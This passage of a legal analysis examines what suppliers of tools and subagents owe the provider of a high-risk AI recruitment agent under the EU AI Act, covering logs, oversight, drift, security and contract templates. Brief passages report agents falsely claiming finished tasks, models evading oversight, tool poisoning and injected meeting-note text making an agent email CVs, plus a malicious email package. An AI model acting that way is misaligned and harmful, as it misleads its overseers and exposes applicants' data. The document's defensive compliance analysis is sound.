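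They propose that providers keep versioned snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and policy settings. The provider would monitor the agent's behaviour against the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and follow a written procedure to decide whether a change is substantial. The Act's logging rules support this approach because, as Schnurr notes, a high-risk system's logs must help to identify situations in which it may undergo a substantial modification. An agent's log should therefore show which tools and descriptions were available in each run and which tools the agent called.

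Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift. This would not ban every agent whose behaviour changes, since a provider can assess the changes it detects. Their reasoning is persuasive because a provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in testing will struggle to show that the agent remains accurate and under effective human oversight. But this is their interpretation of the Act, and it sets a high standard. They acknowledge that no one has yet published the tools needed to show conformity for drift in multi-agent systems. They also presented their conclusion in April 2026 as current law, although the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to recruitment agents.

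### Tools that the deployer adds

The risk that an employer becomes the provider by connecting its own tool depends partly on how the agent is built. Data Protection Report notes that deployers generally cannot substantially modify an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function. An agent that accepts any MCP server is easier to modify, because a deployer can add a function without access to the agent's code.

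Schnurr gives an example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds in performance and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. He considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. He is less certain about milder changes, such as adjusting the scoring weights through vendor-provided settings. By the same reasoning, connecting a public holiday calendar should rarely count as a substantial modification, unlike connecting a background-check service that influences the ranking.

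The recruitment company might never learn of a modification, because according to Schnurr the Act contains no direct duty to notify the original provider. The company can reduce the risk by letting employers connect only tools from an approved menu, and by stating in its instructions which connections its assessment covers. It would then need agreements with the suppliers of those tools.

If the employer goes beyond those limits and becomes the provider, it will need supplier agreements for the whole agent, not only for the tool it added. With separate agreements, it would have to approach the ranking firm, the cloud host, the calendar company and the search service, none of which has dealt with it before. In a chain, it could get much of the information through the recruitment company, which must cooperate with it under Article 25(2), but only if the recruitment company's own agreements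 let it pass on its suppliers' information.

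## What must a tool or subagent supplier tell the provider, and what access must it give?

The recruitment company must base the content of its supplier agreements on its own duties as the provider, because Article 25(4) doesn't list what suppliers must give it. The article refers only to what the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Schnurr has gone furthest in working out what suppliers must share. He proposes categories of information for risk management, data governance, logging, accuracy and security, monitoring after the sale, and serious incidents. He leaves technical documentation, instructions for deployers and human oversight to later work. His categories are a basis for discussion, and he wrote them for suppliers of every kind. For agents, providers also need information he does not list, such as the permissions a tool requests and a record of the steps a subagent took. The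 Act's wording and research on agents support these additions, but no official guidance confirms them yet.

The table shows what the recruitment company would mainly need from two of its suppliers.

| Provider's duty | From the calendar server | From the ranking subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | What each tool can do, and the permissions it requests | Intended purpose, known risks and tests so far |
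| Data governance (Article 10) | Usually nothing | Origin and make-up of the data, and results of bias checks |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Version and interface | Models and tools behind it, with versions |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Each call and its actual result | Each delegated step |
| Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Which actions a person can undo | What a score means, and how to stop a run |
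| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Failure rates and security measures | Error rates, overall and by group |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Notice of changed tools and descriptions | Notice of changed models, instructions and scoring |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Urgent answers and preserved logs | The same, plus help in tracing a score |

### What each duty calls for

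#### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose what their product is for, which risks they have found, what they have done about them and how much they have tested. For example, the ranking firm might disclose that it has compared scores for men and women but has never checked scores for applicants with disabilities, so the recruitment company would know to run that test first.

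A calendar company may never have assessed such risks, so a list of what its tools can do would be more useful. A tool that only reads free times poses little risk. If it can also delete appointments or open their notes, an error or an attack could do much more damage. Nannini and colleagues advise leaving unneeded functions out of the agent's interface. To do that, the recruitment company needs to know every operation the calendar server offers and the narrowest permission that allows each one.

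The server may offer only one broad permission, and it is unclear whether Article 25(4) would require the calendar company to create a narrower one. The word "capabilities" could cover it. However, the recruitment company can block unwanted operations in its own orchestrator, so a new permission seems less necessary. That block would not help if someone stole the agent's login credentials, so the case for a narrower permission is stronger where the calendar contains sensitive notes.

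A subagent's supplier should also disclose which outside actions the subagent takes and whom they affect. Nannini and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, has no method for finding people whom only a subagent's actions affect. If the ranking subagent contacted former employers to confirm dates, the recruitment company would leave those employers out of its assessment unless the ranking firm had mentioned them.

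#### Data governance

Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Schnurr's list for suppliers that provide or integrate data includes the data's type and general content, any quality checks and bias corrections, and how the supplier manages the data. He adds quality metrics, records of the data's composition, known gaps and bias results "where available", so his approach would not require a supplier to produce a bias study it had never done.

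The ranking firm would have the most to disclose. Under Article 10, the data should suit the place and setting in which the system will operate. If the firm trained its subagent on applications to American software companies, the recruitment company needs to know that before it sells the agent to German hospitals. The company should also ask how the firm decided which past applicants counted as good, because a subagent that learned from old hiring decisions may repeat the preferences of the people who made them.

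Article 10 is harder to apply to the general-purpose model. It covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", and does not specify who did the training. A strict reading would require the company to account for the data behind a model that someone else trained on much of the public web. A more workable reading would require detailed information about data that a supplier chose for recruitment, and only a general description of the rest.

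The calendar server's supplier has no training data to report. Search results are also data, but the agent receives them at runtime, so their quality fits better under accuracy.

#### Technical documentation

The provider has to complete its technical documentation before it sells the system. Annex IV of the Act expressly requires the documentation to cover any pre-trained systems or third-party tools and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. The documentation must also list software versions and explain how the components feed into each other.

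The tool list that an MCP server sends covers part of this. The calendar company would have to add the version of the software behind the tools and any outside service that handles the request. If the software has no version numbers, the company should at least record the date of each change.

The recruitment company needs to know which models the subagent runs on, who hosts them, which tools the subagent can call and whether it passes work to further subagents. Otherwise, the company might treat two subagents as independent checks on an applicant when both use the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. The ranking firm may want to keep its standing instructions to the model secret. For most purposes the company can manage without the exact wording, as long as the firm tells it what the model is instructed to reward or penalise and when those instructions change.

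#### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months. Schnurr explains that this is difficult for hosted products because a provider that uses a component through an API typically cannot see the logs on the supplier's side. He suggests that suppliers disclose whether such logs exist, share the relevant ones when the provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring, and give access to them if the product is a cloud service.

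In an agent pipeline, the steps missing from the orchestrator's record are often the most important. The orchestrator can record the CVs it sent to the ranking subagent and the list that came back, but not that the subagent split the CVs into batches, searched the web for only some applicants, and restarted after an error. A log of these steps would show whether the subagent treated applicants alike.

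AAIF recommends that an agent's records show what the agent requested, what happened, and which model and policy version were active at the time. The request and the outcome can differ. Nannini and colleagues describe a study by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. If a subagent returns the message "interview booked", a log of the message proves only that the subagent sent it. The calendar server's record would show whether the booking exists. To match the two records, the suppliers of the subagent and the calendar server both need to store the same reference number for each run.

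The six-month minimum does not clearly apply to logs that only the supplier controls. If the ranking firm deletes its logs after 30 days, the recruitment company cannot use them to investigate a complaint that arrives in the fourth month. The parties need to agree how long the firm will keep them. Because the logs will contain applicants' personal data and perhaps details of the firm's methods, the firm could keep the full record and release only the part for a particular run.

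#### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires instructions that enable employers to interpret the agent's output and use it appropriately. The recruitment company cannot explain a score of 80 unless it knows what the number means. The score might be a predicted chance of success in the job, or it might only show that the applicant matched more keywords than someone who scored 79. The ranking firm should also explain where its scores are unreliable, such as for foreign qualifications or very short CVs.

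Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Nannini and colleagues note that checking an agent's actions afterwards may not be enough if the actions are irreversible and could cause serious harm. A recruiter can cancel a calendar booking, but the applicant may already have received the invitation. The calendar company should therefore disclose, for each operation, whether a person can undo it and whether it sends anyone a message. A draft mode, in which a recruiter approves the booking before the server sends the invitation, would be a "capability" under Article 25(4).

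The recruitment company needs to know what happens to a subagent when a recruiter presses stop. The orchestrator might stop waiting for an answer while the subagent keeps working on the ranking firm's servers, and perhaps keeps contacting people. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model's training can lead it to evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid this. The stop function should therefore be outside the model, and the company needs enough access to test it. They also recommend documenting how autonomous a system is and whether it continues to learn. For a subagent, the supplier may be the only one with this information.

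#### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Schnurr's longest list of supplier information concerns Article 15. It includes average performance, how performance varies between uses and over time, what might make it worse, how the supplier measured it, known errors and vulnerabilities, security safeguards, and updates. He accepts that a provider can in principle test the finished system without this information. It mainly helps the provider find the causes of problems and spot weaknesses that a test of the whole system might miss.

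The recruitment company needs the ranking subagent's test results by group, the size of each group and the ranking firm's definition of an error, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. Suppose the firm tests the subagent on 1,000 applicants and reports an error rate of 5%, which is 50 errors. If 900 of the applicants are under 50 years old and the subagent misjudges 27 of them, the error rate for that group is 3%. The other 23 errors are among the 100 older applicants, so the error rate for them is 23%.

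The company needs to know how often calls to the calendar server fail, how often the server returns outdated information, and what a failure looks like. If the server returns an empty list when it is overloaded, the agent may conclude that a recruiter has no free time and drop the applicant's interview.

Security information matters more for an agent than for most software because an attack can spread from one tool to another. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues which found that current defences can limit individual failures but do not prevent that spread. The defences also do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately has. For example, a flaw in the calendar server could allow hostile text in a meeting note to make the agent email CVs to a stranger.

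Such flaws are not rare. In a 2025 study of open-source MCP servers, Hasan and colleagues found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains harmful instructions for the model, in 5.5%. These figures come from automated scans of public code, so they may include false alarms and do not measure the security of commercial hosted servers. A customer cannot scan the code of a closed hosted server, so it has good reason to ask the supplier for the supplier's own test results.

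A small code change can make a tool harmful. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on a tool server for sending email that was publicly available on npm. The package imitated a real email company's product and worked normally for 15 versions. The next version added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. A check that compared only the tools' names and descriptions would have missed the change.

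A duty to give notice would not have helped either, since the publisher of the package was the attacker. Testing each new version before using it might have helped, and so might a statement from the real email company about which packages were its own. The recruitment company should therefore ask suppliers how to confirm that a package or web address is genuine.

#### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including, where relevant, its interactions with other AI systems. Schnurr wants suppliers to report significant changes in a product's purpose, as well as new risks, performance limits and vulnerabilities. Suppliers of products that continue to learn would also report any new risks the learning has created.

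A supplier of agent components has to give notice even of changes that an ordinary software company might consider too small to mention. These include a reworded tool description, a new default meeting length, a revised instruction to the subagent's model and a switch to another model. An MCP server can signal to a connected agent that the server's list of tools has changed, but the signal arrives after the change and does not explain it.

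Advance notice is most useful if the old version stays available for a while. The ranking firm could run both versions for a month so the recruitment company could submit the same 200 test CVs to each and compare the shortlists. That would be a form of technical access, and it is probably necessary for an influential subagent.

Schnurr recommends that providers, in turn, alert suppliers to incidents that the suppliers' products caused or influenced. If the recruitment company notices that women's scores have fallen and tells the ranking firm, the firm can correct the fault for its other customers too.

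#### Serious incidents

A serious incident under the Act includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a shortlist that unlawfully discriminates could qualify. The provider normally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, but has only 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Schnurr's categories here resemble those for monitoring, but suppliers would have to respond faster and in more detail. They would also disclose incidents involving the same product in other customers' systems. The recruitment company might then learn of a fault before it affected its own applicants.

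Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authorities. The ranking firm hosts its subagent, so it might replace the faulty version in a routine update the next morning. The company should be able to ask the firm to preserve that version and its logs immediately.

### Which requests can a supplier refuse?

Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as requiring each request to be necessary for a specific duty, with a supplier owing more if its product has more influence on the system's risks. The recruitment company could apply this by naming the relevant article next to each question. On this reading, it could clearly ask the ranking firm for error rates by age group, which it needs for Articles 10 and 15, but not for the names of the firm's other customers, which it doesn't need for any duty.

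Many requests fall between these two. The company may want the source code of the calendar server to check its security. Article 15 gives it a legitimate reason to ask, but a recent security test and a list of open vulnerabilities would normally be enough. The company also needs to know whether the search results depend on the user's location or earlier searches, because that might cause it to treat two applicants differently for reasons unrelated to them. It does not need the search company's formula for ordering the results.

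Under Schnurr's minimum standard, a supplier also can't tell the provider to find out the answer itself if the provider has no reasonable way to do so. The recruitment company can test whether the calendar server books the right hour. It can also test the ranking subagent with pairs of CVs, but it probably does not have thousands of past applications with known outcomes. If the ranking firm has them, the company has a good claim to the test results, though not necessarily to the applications themselves.

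A weakness of the influence test is that the provider may need information from the supplier before it can apply it. For example, the company may not know that a calendar server returns the notes attached to each meeting. If those notes enter the model's input before the ranking is final, a recruiter's private comment about an applicant could affect the result. Influence also depends on more than how much AI a product contains, because a simple tool with permission to send email can do more damage than a sophisticated one that can only read.

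The provider could first ask every supplier the same few questions: what the product does, what it can read, what it can change, which outside services it uses and how the supplier will announce changes. It would then put further questions only to suppliers whose answers showed a significant risk, which would limit the burden on minor suppliers. A supplier that has never measured something should be able to answer that it does not know. The provider would then have to run the test itself, arrange for someone else to do it or choose another product.

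### Publishing, sharing in confidence and independent checks

Besides confidential sharing and independent checks, Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general facts about their products. He also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unasked from information it gives on request. For the recruitment agent, this might work as follows.

| Information | Who starts the exchange? | Method |
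|---|---|---|
| Tools, permissions and known limits | Supplier | Published for each version |
| Planned change to a model or tool description | Supplier | Direct notice before the change |
| Error rates by group | Provider | In confidence |
| Steps behind one disputed ranking | Provider | In confidence, for that run only |
| Security flaw with no fix yet | Supplier | Private warning, with enough detail to reduce the risk |
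| Confidential training data or scoring method | Provider | Independent check, with a report of the findings |

Publication takes the least work, because the calendar company can answer a question once for all its customers. Schnurr adds that the supplier should always state which version the information describes. Few developers of agents seem to publish much about safety. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Agent Index, a survey of a few dozen deployed products, found that fewer than 20% of developers disclose a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% report an external safety evaluation. The survey covers public information, so some of these developers may disclose more to customers under contract, but it suggests that the recruitment company cannot rely on its suppliers' websites.

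To send information unasked, a supplier must keep contact details for every provider that uses its product in a high-risk system. The owner of a public tool server often lacks these details, but could let customers register an address for notices. Giving information on request suits questions that only the provider can frame, such as why the subagent gave one nurse a lower score than another.

Suppliers have less reason to keep test results secret than things a competitor could copy. The ranking firm may worry that its error rates will reach a rival, but the company has to give employers accuracy figures only for the whole agent, so it could use the firm's figures in its own tests and documentation without publishing them. With a security flaw, the danger comes from attackers. Schnurr recommends sharing such information promptly through agreed channels.

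For an independent check, the two companies would first agree on the questions, such as whether the training data included enough applicants over 50. The ranking firm would then give the checker access to the data, and the checker would report the numbers and the limits of its method. A certificate with only the word "passed" would be of little use to the recruitment company, which has to describe its data and tests in the technical documentation. The recruitment company would also have to consider who chose and paid the checker.

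### What model developers already owe

The developer of a general-purpose model already has to inform companies that build AI systems on it, whether or not those systems are high-risk. Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation that gives these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

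In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that includes a form for meeting these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, commits developers that sign the code to giving the relevant parts of the form to companies building on the model, keeping it up to date and retaining old versions for ten years after the model's release. Signatories also promise to answer those companies' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. According to AAIF, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere.

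These promises do not depend on a direct contract. The recruitment company buys its model through a cloud host, but it can still ask a signatory directly because it is building the model into its own system. That avoids some of the uncertainty over whether Article 25(4) reaches upstream suppliers. For the model behind the ranking subagent, the ranking firm is the more obvious company to ask, because it integrated that model.

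The form leaves out much of what a high-risk provider needs. It has no field for error rates, so the recruitment company would have to request them separately. The developer does not have to give its customers the sections on how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. Those sections are for the AI Office and national authorities, as is evidence that a copy of the model is authentic. Oliver and Bommasani do not include a promise to warn customers before a model changes, share logs, provide a test environment or help investigate an incident.

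Even the 14-day limit may be too long. If the recruitment company asked the developer about a serious incident two days after learning of it, a reply on the last permitted day would arrive after the 15-day reporting deadline. The Act lets the company file an incomplete report first, but it would have to do so without knowing whether the model caused the incident. An agreement under Article 25(4) could set a shorter limit for emergencies.

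Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for these agreements and accepts that high-risk uses may require more. He also suggests showing highly sensitive information to regulators. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can already request the restricted parts of the form, including for a national authority assessing a high-risk system built on another company's model. This helps the authority judge the recruitment agent, but it does not help the recruitment company write its own documentation.

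Article 53(1)(b) and the code apply only to general-purpose models, so they do not cover the calendar server, the small model that only scores CVs or the ranking subagent as a system. For those products, the provider has to rely mainly on Article 25(4).

### What the quality-management standard adds

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have now finalised their draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application to 14 October. The law firm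 Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is therefore presumed to comply with Article 17.

The presumption does not cover Article 25(4), and the standard is addressed to providers, not suppliers. Its supply-chain rules still matter because they affect what providers will ask for. The public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), would require a provider to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, reassess them and keep records, although the final wording may differ. The criteria would have to reflect the supplied product's likely effect on the AI system and the system's risk, which is close to Schnurr's test of influence.

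The draft also requires the provider to keep supplied products and services under the control of its quality management system and to decide how to verify that they meet its requirements. The recruitment company could check the hosted ranking subagent by running the same set of CVs through it every week and recording any unexpected change in the scores. The draft mentions a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software, as a way to track versions. For a subagent, a useful list would include its models and the tools it can call.

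The draft is less strict on security. The provider "should" give suppliers requirements on the absence of known vulnerabilities and the disclosure of future ones, and "should" in a standard marks a recommendation. However, the provider "shall" monitor its suppliers, which is a requirement for anyone claiming to follow the standard.

A provider could use the draft standard to support its requests under Article 25(4). If it has to monitor the ranking firm as part of its quality management system, it can argue that it needs regular performance figures to comply with Article 17. The firm could reply that the standard is voluntary and that the provider could comply in another way. That reply would be weak against a request for basic performance figures, because any adequate quality management system would need them. It would be stronger against a demand to inspect the firm's offices, which the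 draft standard mentions only as something the provider might intend to do.

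## Which contract terms can the parties use?

The recruitment company has to turn what it needs from each supplier into wording that the supplier will sign. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to offer model terms, but the Office does not seem to have drafted any. The parties can take some of the wording from the Commission's clauses for public buyers and from a set by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association for technology lawyers. For many hosted tools, they will start from the supplier's own standard terms.

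### What the AI Office may publish

The AI Office may draw up voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, under the second subparagraph of Article 25(4) (reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk). If it does, it must take account of contractual requirements in particular sectors or business cases, and publish the terms free of charge in an easily usable electronic format. The terms are meant to make cooperation along the value chain easier, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 90*.

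The word "may" means that the AI Office is not required to write the terms, and the Act sets no date for them. The duty to have an agreement applies whether or not the terms exist. If the recruitment company has no agreement with the ranking firm in December 2027, it cannot use the lack of an AI Office template as a defence.

Any model terms the AI Office recommends are voluntary, so the parties may change or ignore them. The Act presumes that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, but it does not presume that a company using the model terms complies with Article 25(4). An authority would find it awkward to criticise wording that the Commission's AI Office had recommended, but it could still criticise how the parties filled in the blanks. Article 25(4) requires them to specify the help that the particular provider needs, and a template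 cannot contain the list of tests for a particular ranking subagent.

The reference to sectors and business cases suggests several sets of terms, or one set with optional parts. A hospital's supplier may have to adapt its commitments to medical device law, which does not apply to a recruitment company. The Act does not define "business cases", but the phrase could reasonably cover differences in how companies sell their products. A free calendar server with ten thousand users and a subagent built for one customer need different terms, even if both are used in the same agent.

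#### No sign of a draft

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no draft of the model terms, no consultation on them and no planned date. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets of guidance for 2026, but no model contract terms. Two of the sets include templates, one for assessing effects on fundamental rights and one for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

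Uuk reports in his newsletter of 24 November that the Commission is consulting on the fundamental rights template until 15 January 2027, but he mentions no work on contract terms. The AI Office had a good reason to put that template first, because the deployers concerned will have to use it, whereas the model terms will be voluntary.

The AI Office could still publish terms before Article 25 starts to apply to recruitment systems in December 2027. They would have to appear well before then to be of much use, since a provider with a dozen suppliers may need months to negotiate with them all. Companies that sign their own agreements in the meantime could include a clause that lets either side renegotiate once official terms exist.

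#### What the terms could contain

In the most developed proposal, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office go through the high-risk requirements one at a time. For each requirement, the terms would list the categories of information a supplier might hold and match each category with a way of sharing it, such as publication or a confidential exchange. The terms could also standardise independent checks of sensitive material, so that the recruitment company and the ranking firm would not have to invent rules about who chooses the checker and what the checker may report.

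Schnurr also wants agreements to set out what happens when something goes wrong, for example if a supplier cannot or will not hand over information. This matters because Article 25(4) has no dispute procedure of its own. For an agent, the terms might let the provider suspend a tool without paying for it during the suspension, or, if the supplier has no test results to share, require the supplier to pay for an outside test.

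Schnurr warns against rigid rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, and wants the AI Office to offer optional routes to compliance. This conflicts somewhat with his wish for greater certainty. A clause requiring "reasonable notice" of changes will still apply when agent designs change, but the calendar company and its customers may argue about whether three days is reasonable. Schnurr accepts that fixed thresholds, even imprecise ones, can be better than uncertainty. A sensible compromise would be a default number of days that the parties could change.

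Defaults also affect bargaining. Schnurr points out that the positions authorities take will influence what the parties agree. If the AI Office recommended 30 days' notice, a small provider could ask a large supplier for 30 days without having to justify the figure. But if it recommended five days, the supplier could present that as the official standard and refuse to discuss a longer period. A weak template could therefore leave some providers worse off than no template.

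### Could there be terms for subagents and models?

The duty in the first subparagraph of Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes". The subparagraph on model contract terms lists only tools, services, components and processes. On a strict reading, the AI Office could write model terms for the calendar server but not for the ranking subagent, which is an AI system, or for the AI model the orchestrator calls.

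Part of this mismatch was in the original Act. In that wording, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the duty covered AI systems but the sentence on model terms did not. The July 2026 amendment widened the gap by adding AI models to the duty but not to the sentence on model terms. Recital 90 lists the same four items as that sentence and doesn't explain the difference.

Nothing in the recitals suggests that the legislators deliberately left AI systems out of the provision on model terms, though one can argue that they did. They had AI systems in mind when they wrote the first list, and they may have thought that a company selling a whole AI system could negotiate its own contracts. The model terms would then be for sellers of ordinary software who know little about the Act. That policy would be coherent, but the parties would have no template where the supplier has the most influence on who gets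 an interview.

The wider reading is more convincing. Recital 97 describes models as essential components of AI systems, and the AI Act Service Desk accepts in its FAQ that general-purpose AI systems can be components of high-risk ones. A subagent that the company calls over the internet also fits the word "service". These arguments are not conclusive, because they make the separate mention of AI systems in the first subparagraph partly redundant. But the stakes are low, because the authority would only be recommending wording that nobody has to use. A strict reading makes much more sense when an authority wants to impose a fine.

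The Commission can also publish such terms in other ways. It issued model clauses for buying AI systems in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so it evidently did not need Article 25(4) to publish them. It could attach sample clauses for subagents to its guidelines on Article 25. The omission is therefore unlikely to prevent official terms for subagents, although a cautious AI Office might cite it as a reason to delay them.

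If the AI Office did write model terms, it would have to decide how they should deal with Article 25(2). A company that turns a general-purpose agent into a CV scorer may be owed help under both Article 25(2) and Article 25(4). The contract would then naturally centre on the three items in Article 25(2), which are necessary information, technical access and other assistance.

### The guidelines on Article 25

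The model terms would supply text for the agreement. They are separate from the guidelines that the Commission is preparing on Article 25, which would explain how the Commission reads the law, including which suppliers need an agreement.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*, the Commission must develop guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements (Articles 8 to 15), the value-chain rules (Article 25) and the duties of deployers (Article 26). It must involve the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and pay particular attention to smaller companies, local public authorities and the sectors most affected. It must also take account of the state of the art and relevant standards.

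| | Model terms | Guidelines on Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 25(4), second subparagraph | Article 96(1)(a) |
| Author | AI Office | Commission |
| Obligation to write them | No | Yes |
| Deadline in the Act | None | None |
| Main use for a provider | Drafting the agreement | Working out who needs one and what it must cover |
| Position in early December 2026 | No sign of a draft | Planned for 2026, but apparently not published |

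The guidelines have no deadline, although the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish related guidelines, on how the Act fits with product safety law, by 1 August 2027.

The Commission announced on 4 December 2025 that it would develop guidelines on "responsibilities along the AI value chain" in 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). The draft it published in May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the obligations to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (Agence Europe, 2026) likewise reports that further guidelines would help companies comply.

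However, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a page on a Portuguese government website, describes guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25 as open to consultation until 23 June 2026. That was the original closing date for the classification draft, so the page probably confuses the two sets of guidelines. The mistake may have arisen because the same consultation also invited views on future guidelines about the value chain, as reported in humanxai's *The Commission's High-Risk AI Guidelines* (2026), an article on a small AI news site. If that report is right, the Commission was still collecting ideas on Article 25 last summer.

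*Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an undated overview by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists Commission guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on Article 25. The classification draft came out more than three months after its legal deadline of 2 February 2026. The guidelines on Article 25 could plausibly be delayed until 2027.

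For someone drafting an agreement now, the guidelines matter more than the model terms. A company can write a decent clause on logs without official help, but it needs guidance on whether the search service or the developer of the ranking firm's model needs an agreement at all.

### The Commission's clauses for public buyers

The closest thing to an official template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are for a public body that buys a high-risk AI system and the company that sells it. If a ministry bought the recruitment agent, the ministry would normally be the deployer and the recruitment company the provider. The clauses therefore cover the sale of the finished agent, not the earlier agreements between the provider and its suppliers that Article 25(4) requires.

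The EU model contractual AI clauses carry the Commission's name, but their disclaimer describes them as a working document in progress that does not reflect an official position. Whoever uses them bears full responsibility, according to the disclaimer. Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* reports that legal experts drafted an earlier version, which specialists in Living-in.EU's legal and financial groups reviewed. The Commission's industry department and a network of large public buyers joined the review at two roundtables. There is also a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

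The law firm Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* describes the clauses as a practical tool for any private organisation that buys or sells AI, particularly high-risk AI. On that view, the recruitment company could take the public buyer's place and the ranking firm the seller's. This should work fairly well, because the ranking subagent is probably a high-risk system in its own right, and its maker has to meet the same requirements.

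The full set of clauses would work badly for the calendar server, which has no training data to make promises about. If a provider sent the full set to every supplier, those that do not sell AI would probably quickly refuse it.

Clauses adapted for an agent pipeline have to account for the product being a live service that other software calls thousands of times. The agreement needs to identify the version in use at any moment, including tool descriptions. It should require the supplier to attach a shared reference to each call, so that the two companies can match their logs, and to disclose any further subagents or outside tools it relies on. The provider also needs permission to pass information to employers, authorities and any company that later takes over as provider.

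The clauses can affect suppliers even if nobody adapts them. If the recruitment company signs them with a ministry, it makes promises about the whole agent, including parts it does not control. The company would be wise to get matching promises from the ranking firm and the cloud host first. Otherwise it could owe the ministry an explanation that its suppliers have no duty to give.

#### Sanchez-Graells's criticism

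Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, has followed the clauses through several versions. His *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* makes two complaints about the revision. The accompanying commentary concedes that the clauses are not a full contract, and his first complaint is that it gives buyers no useful help in fitting them into one.

Sanchez-Graells also complains that the substance of the clauses has hardly changed. He regards Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as an all-important part of the contract, but the only addition he finds there is a paragraph referring to the AI Act. More generally, he argues that public bodies need much more than model clauses if they want AI to be trustworthy and accountable.

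The Commission partly concedes his point about completeness, since its disclaimer presents the clauses as unfinished, but it does not answer his point about accuracy. Cooley's favourable account shows that practitioners find the clauses useful as a starting point, which is compatible with most of his argument.

His objection is even stronger under Article 25(4), because the parties have to *specify* the help and a supplier learns nothing new about the provider's needs from a cross-reference to the AI Act. If the ranking firm promised only that its subagent would have "an appropriate level of accuracy", the recruitment company would get a restatement of its own legal duty and no error rates. The useful details are those a template leaves blank, such as the measure of accuracy, the groups to compare, the minimum result and what happens if an update falls below it.

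### The Society for Computers and Law's clauses

SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) are closer to the relationship in Article 25(4), because clause 40 is headed "Third Party Suppliers to Providers". Here, that relationship is between the recruitment company and the businesses that supply its tools.

Clause 40 can take up little more than a page, since it begins on page 49 of the document and the next clause begins on page 50. That is enough room to state a general duty to help, but not to describe the tests, logs and notices for a particular subagent. The parties would need to add a schedule for each product, which is sensible anyway because the main clauses can then stay the same for every supplier.

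The rest of the set is useful because Article 25(4) covers only the help that a supplier gives, while a working contract also has to deal with money, liability and how the agreement ends. The clauses around clause 40 cover complaints, compensation for infringing someone's intellectual property, suspension and termination.

The last two need care in an agent pipeline. If the ranking firm suspends its service, the agent may stop in the middle of a recruitment round, with half the applicants scored. If the contract ends, the recruitment company will still need logs and answers about rankings from earlier months. An ordinary termination clause might end the supplier's duty to help on the same day as the service, so the agreement should expressly continue that duty for as long as the provider may have to investigate.

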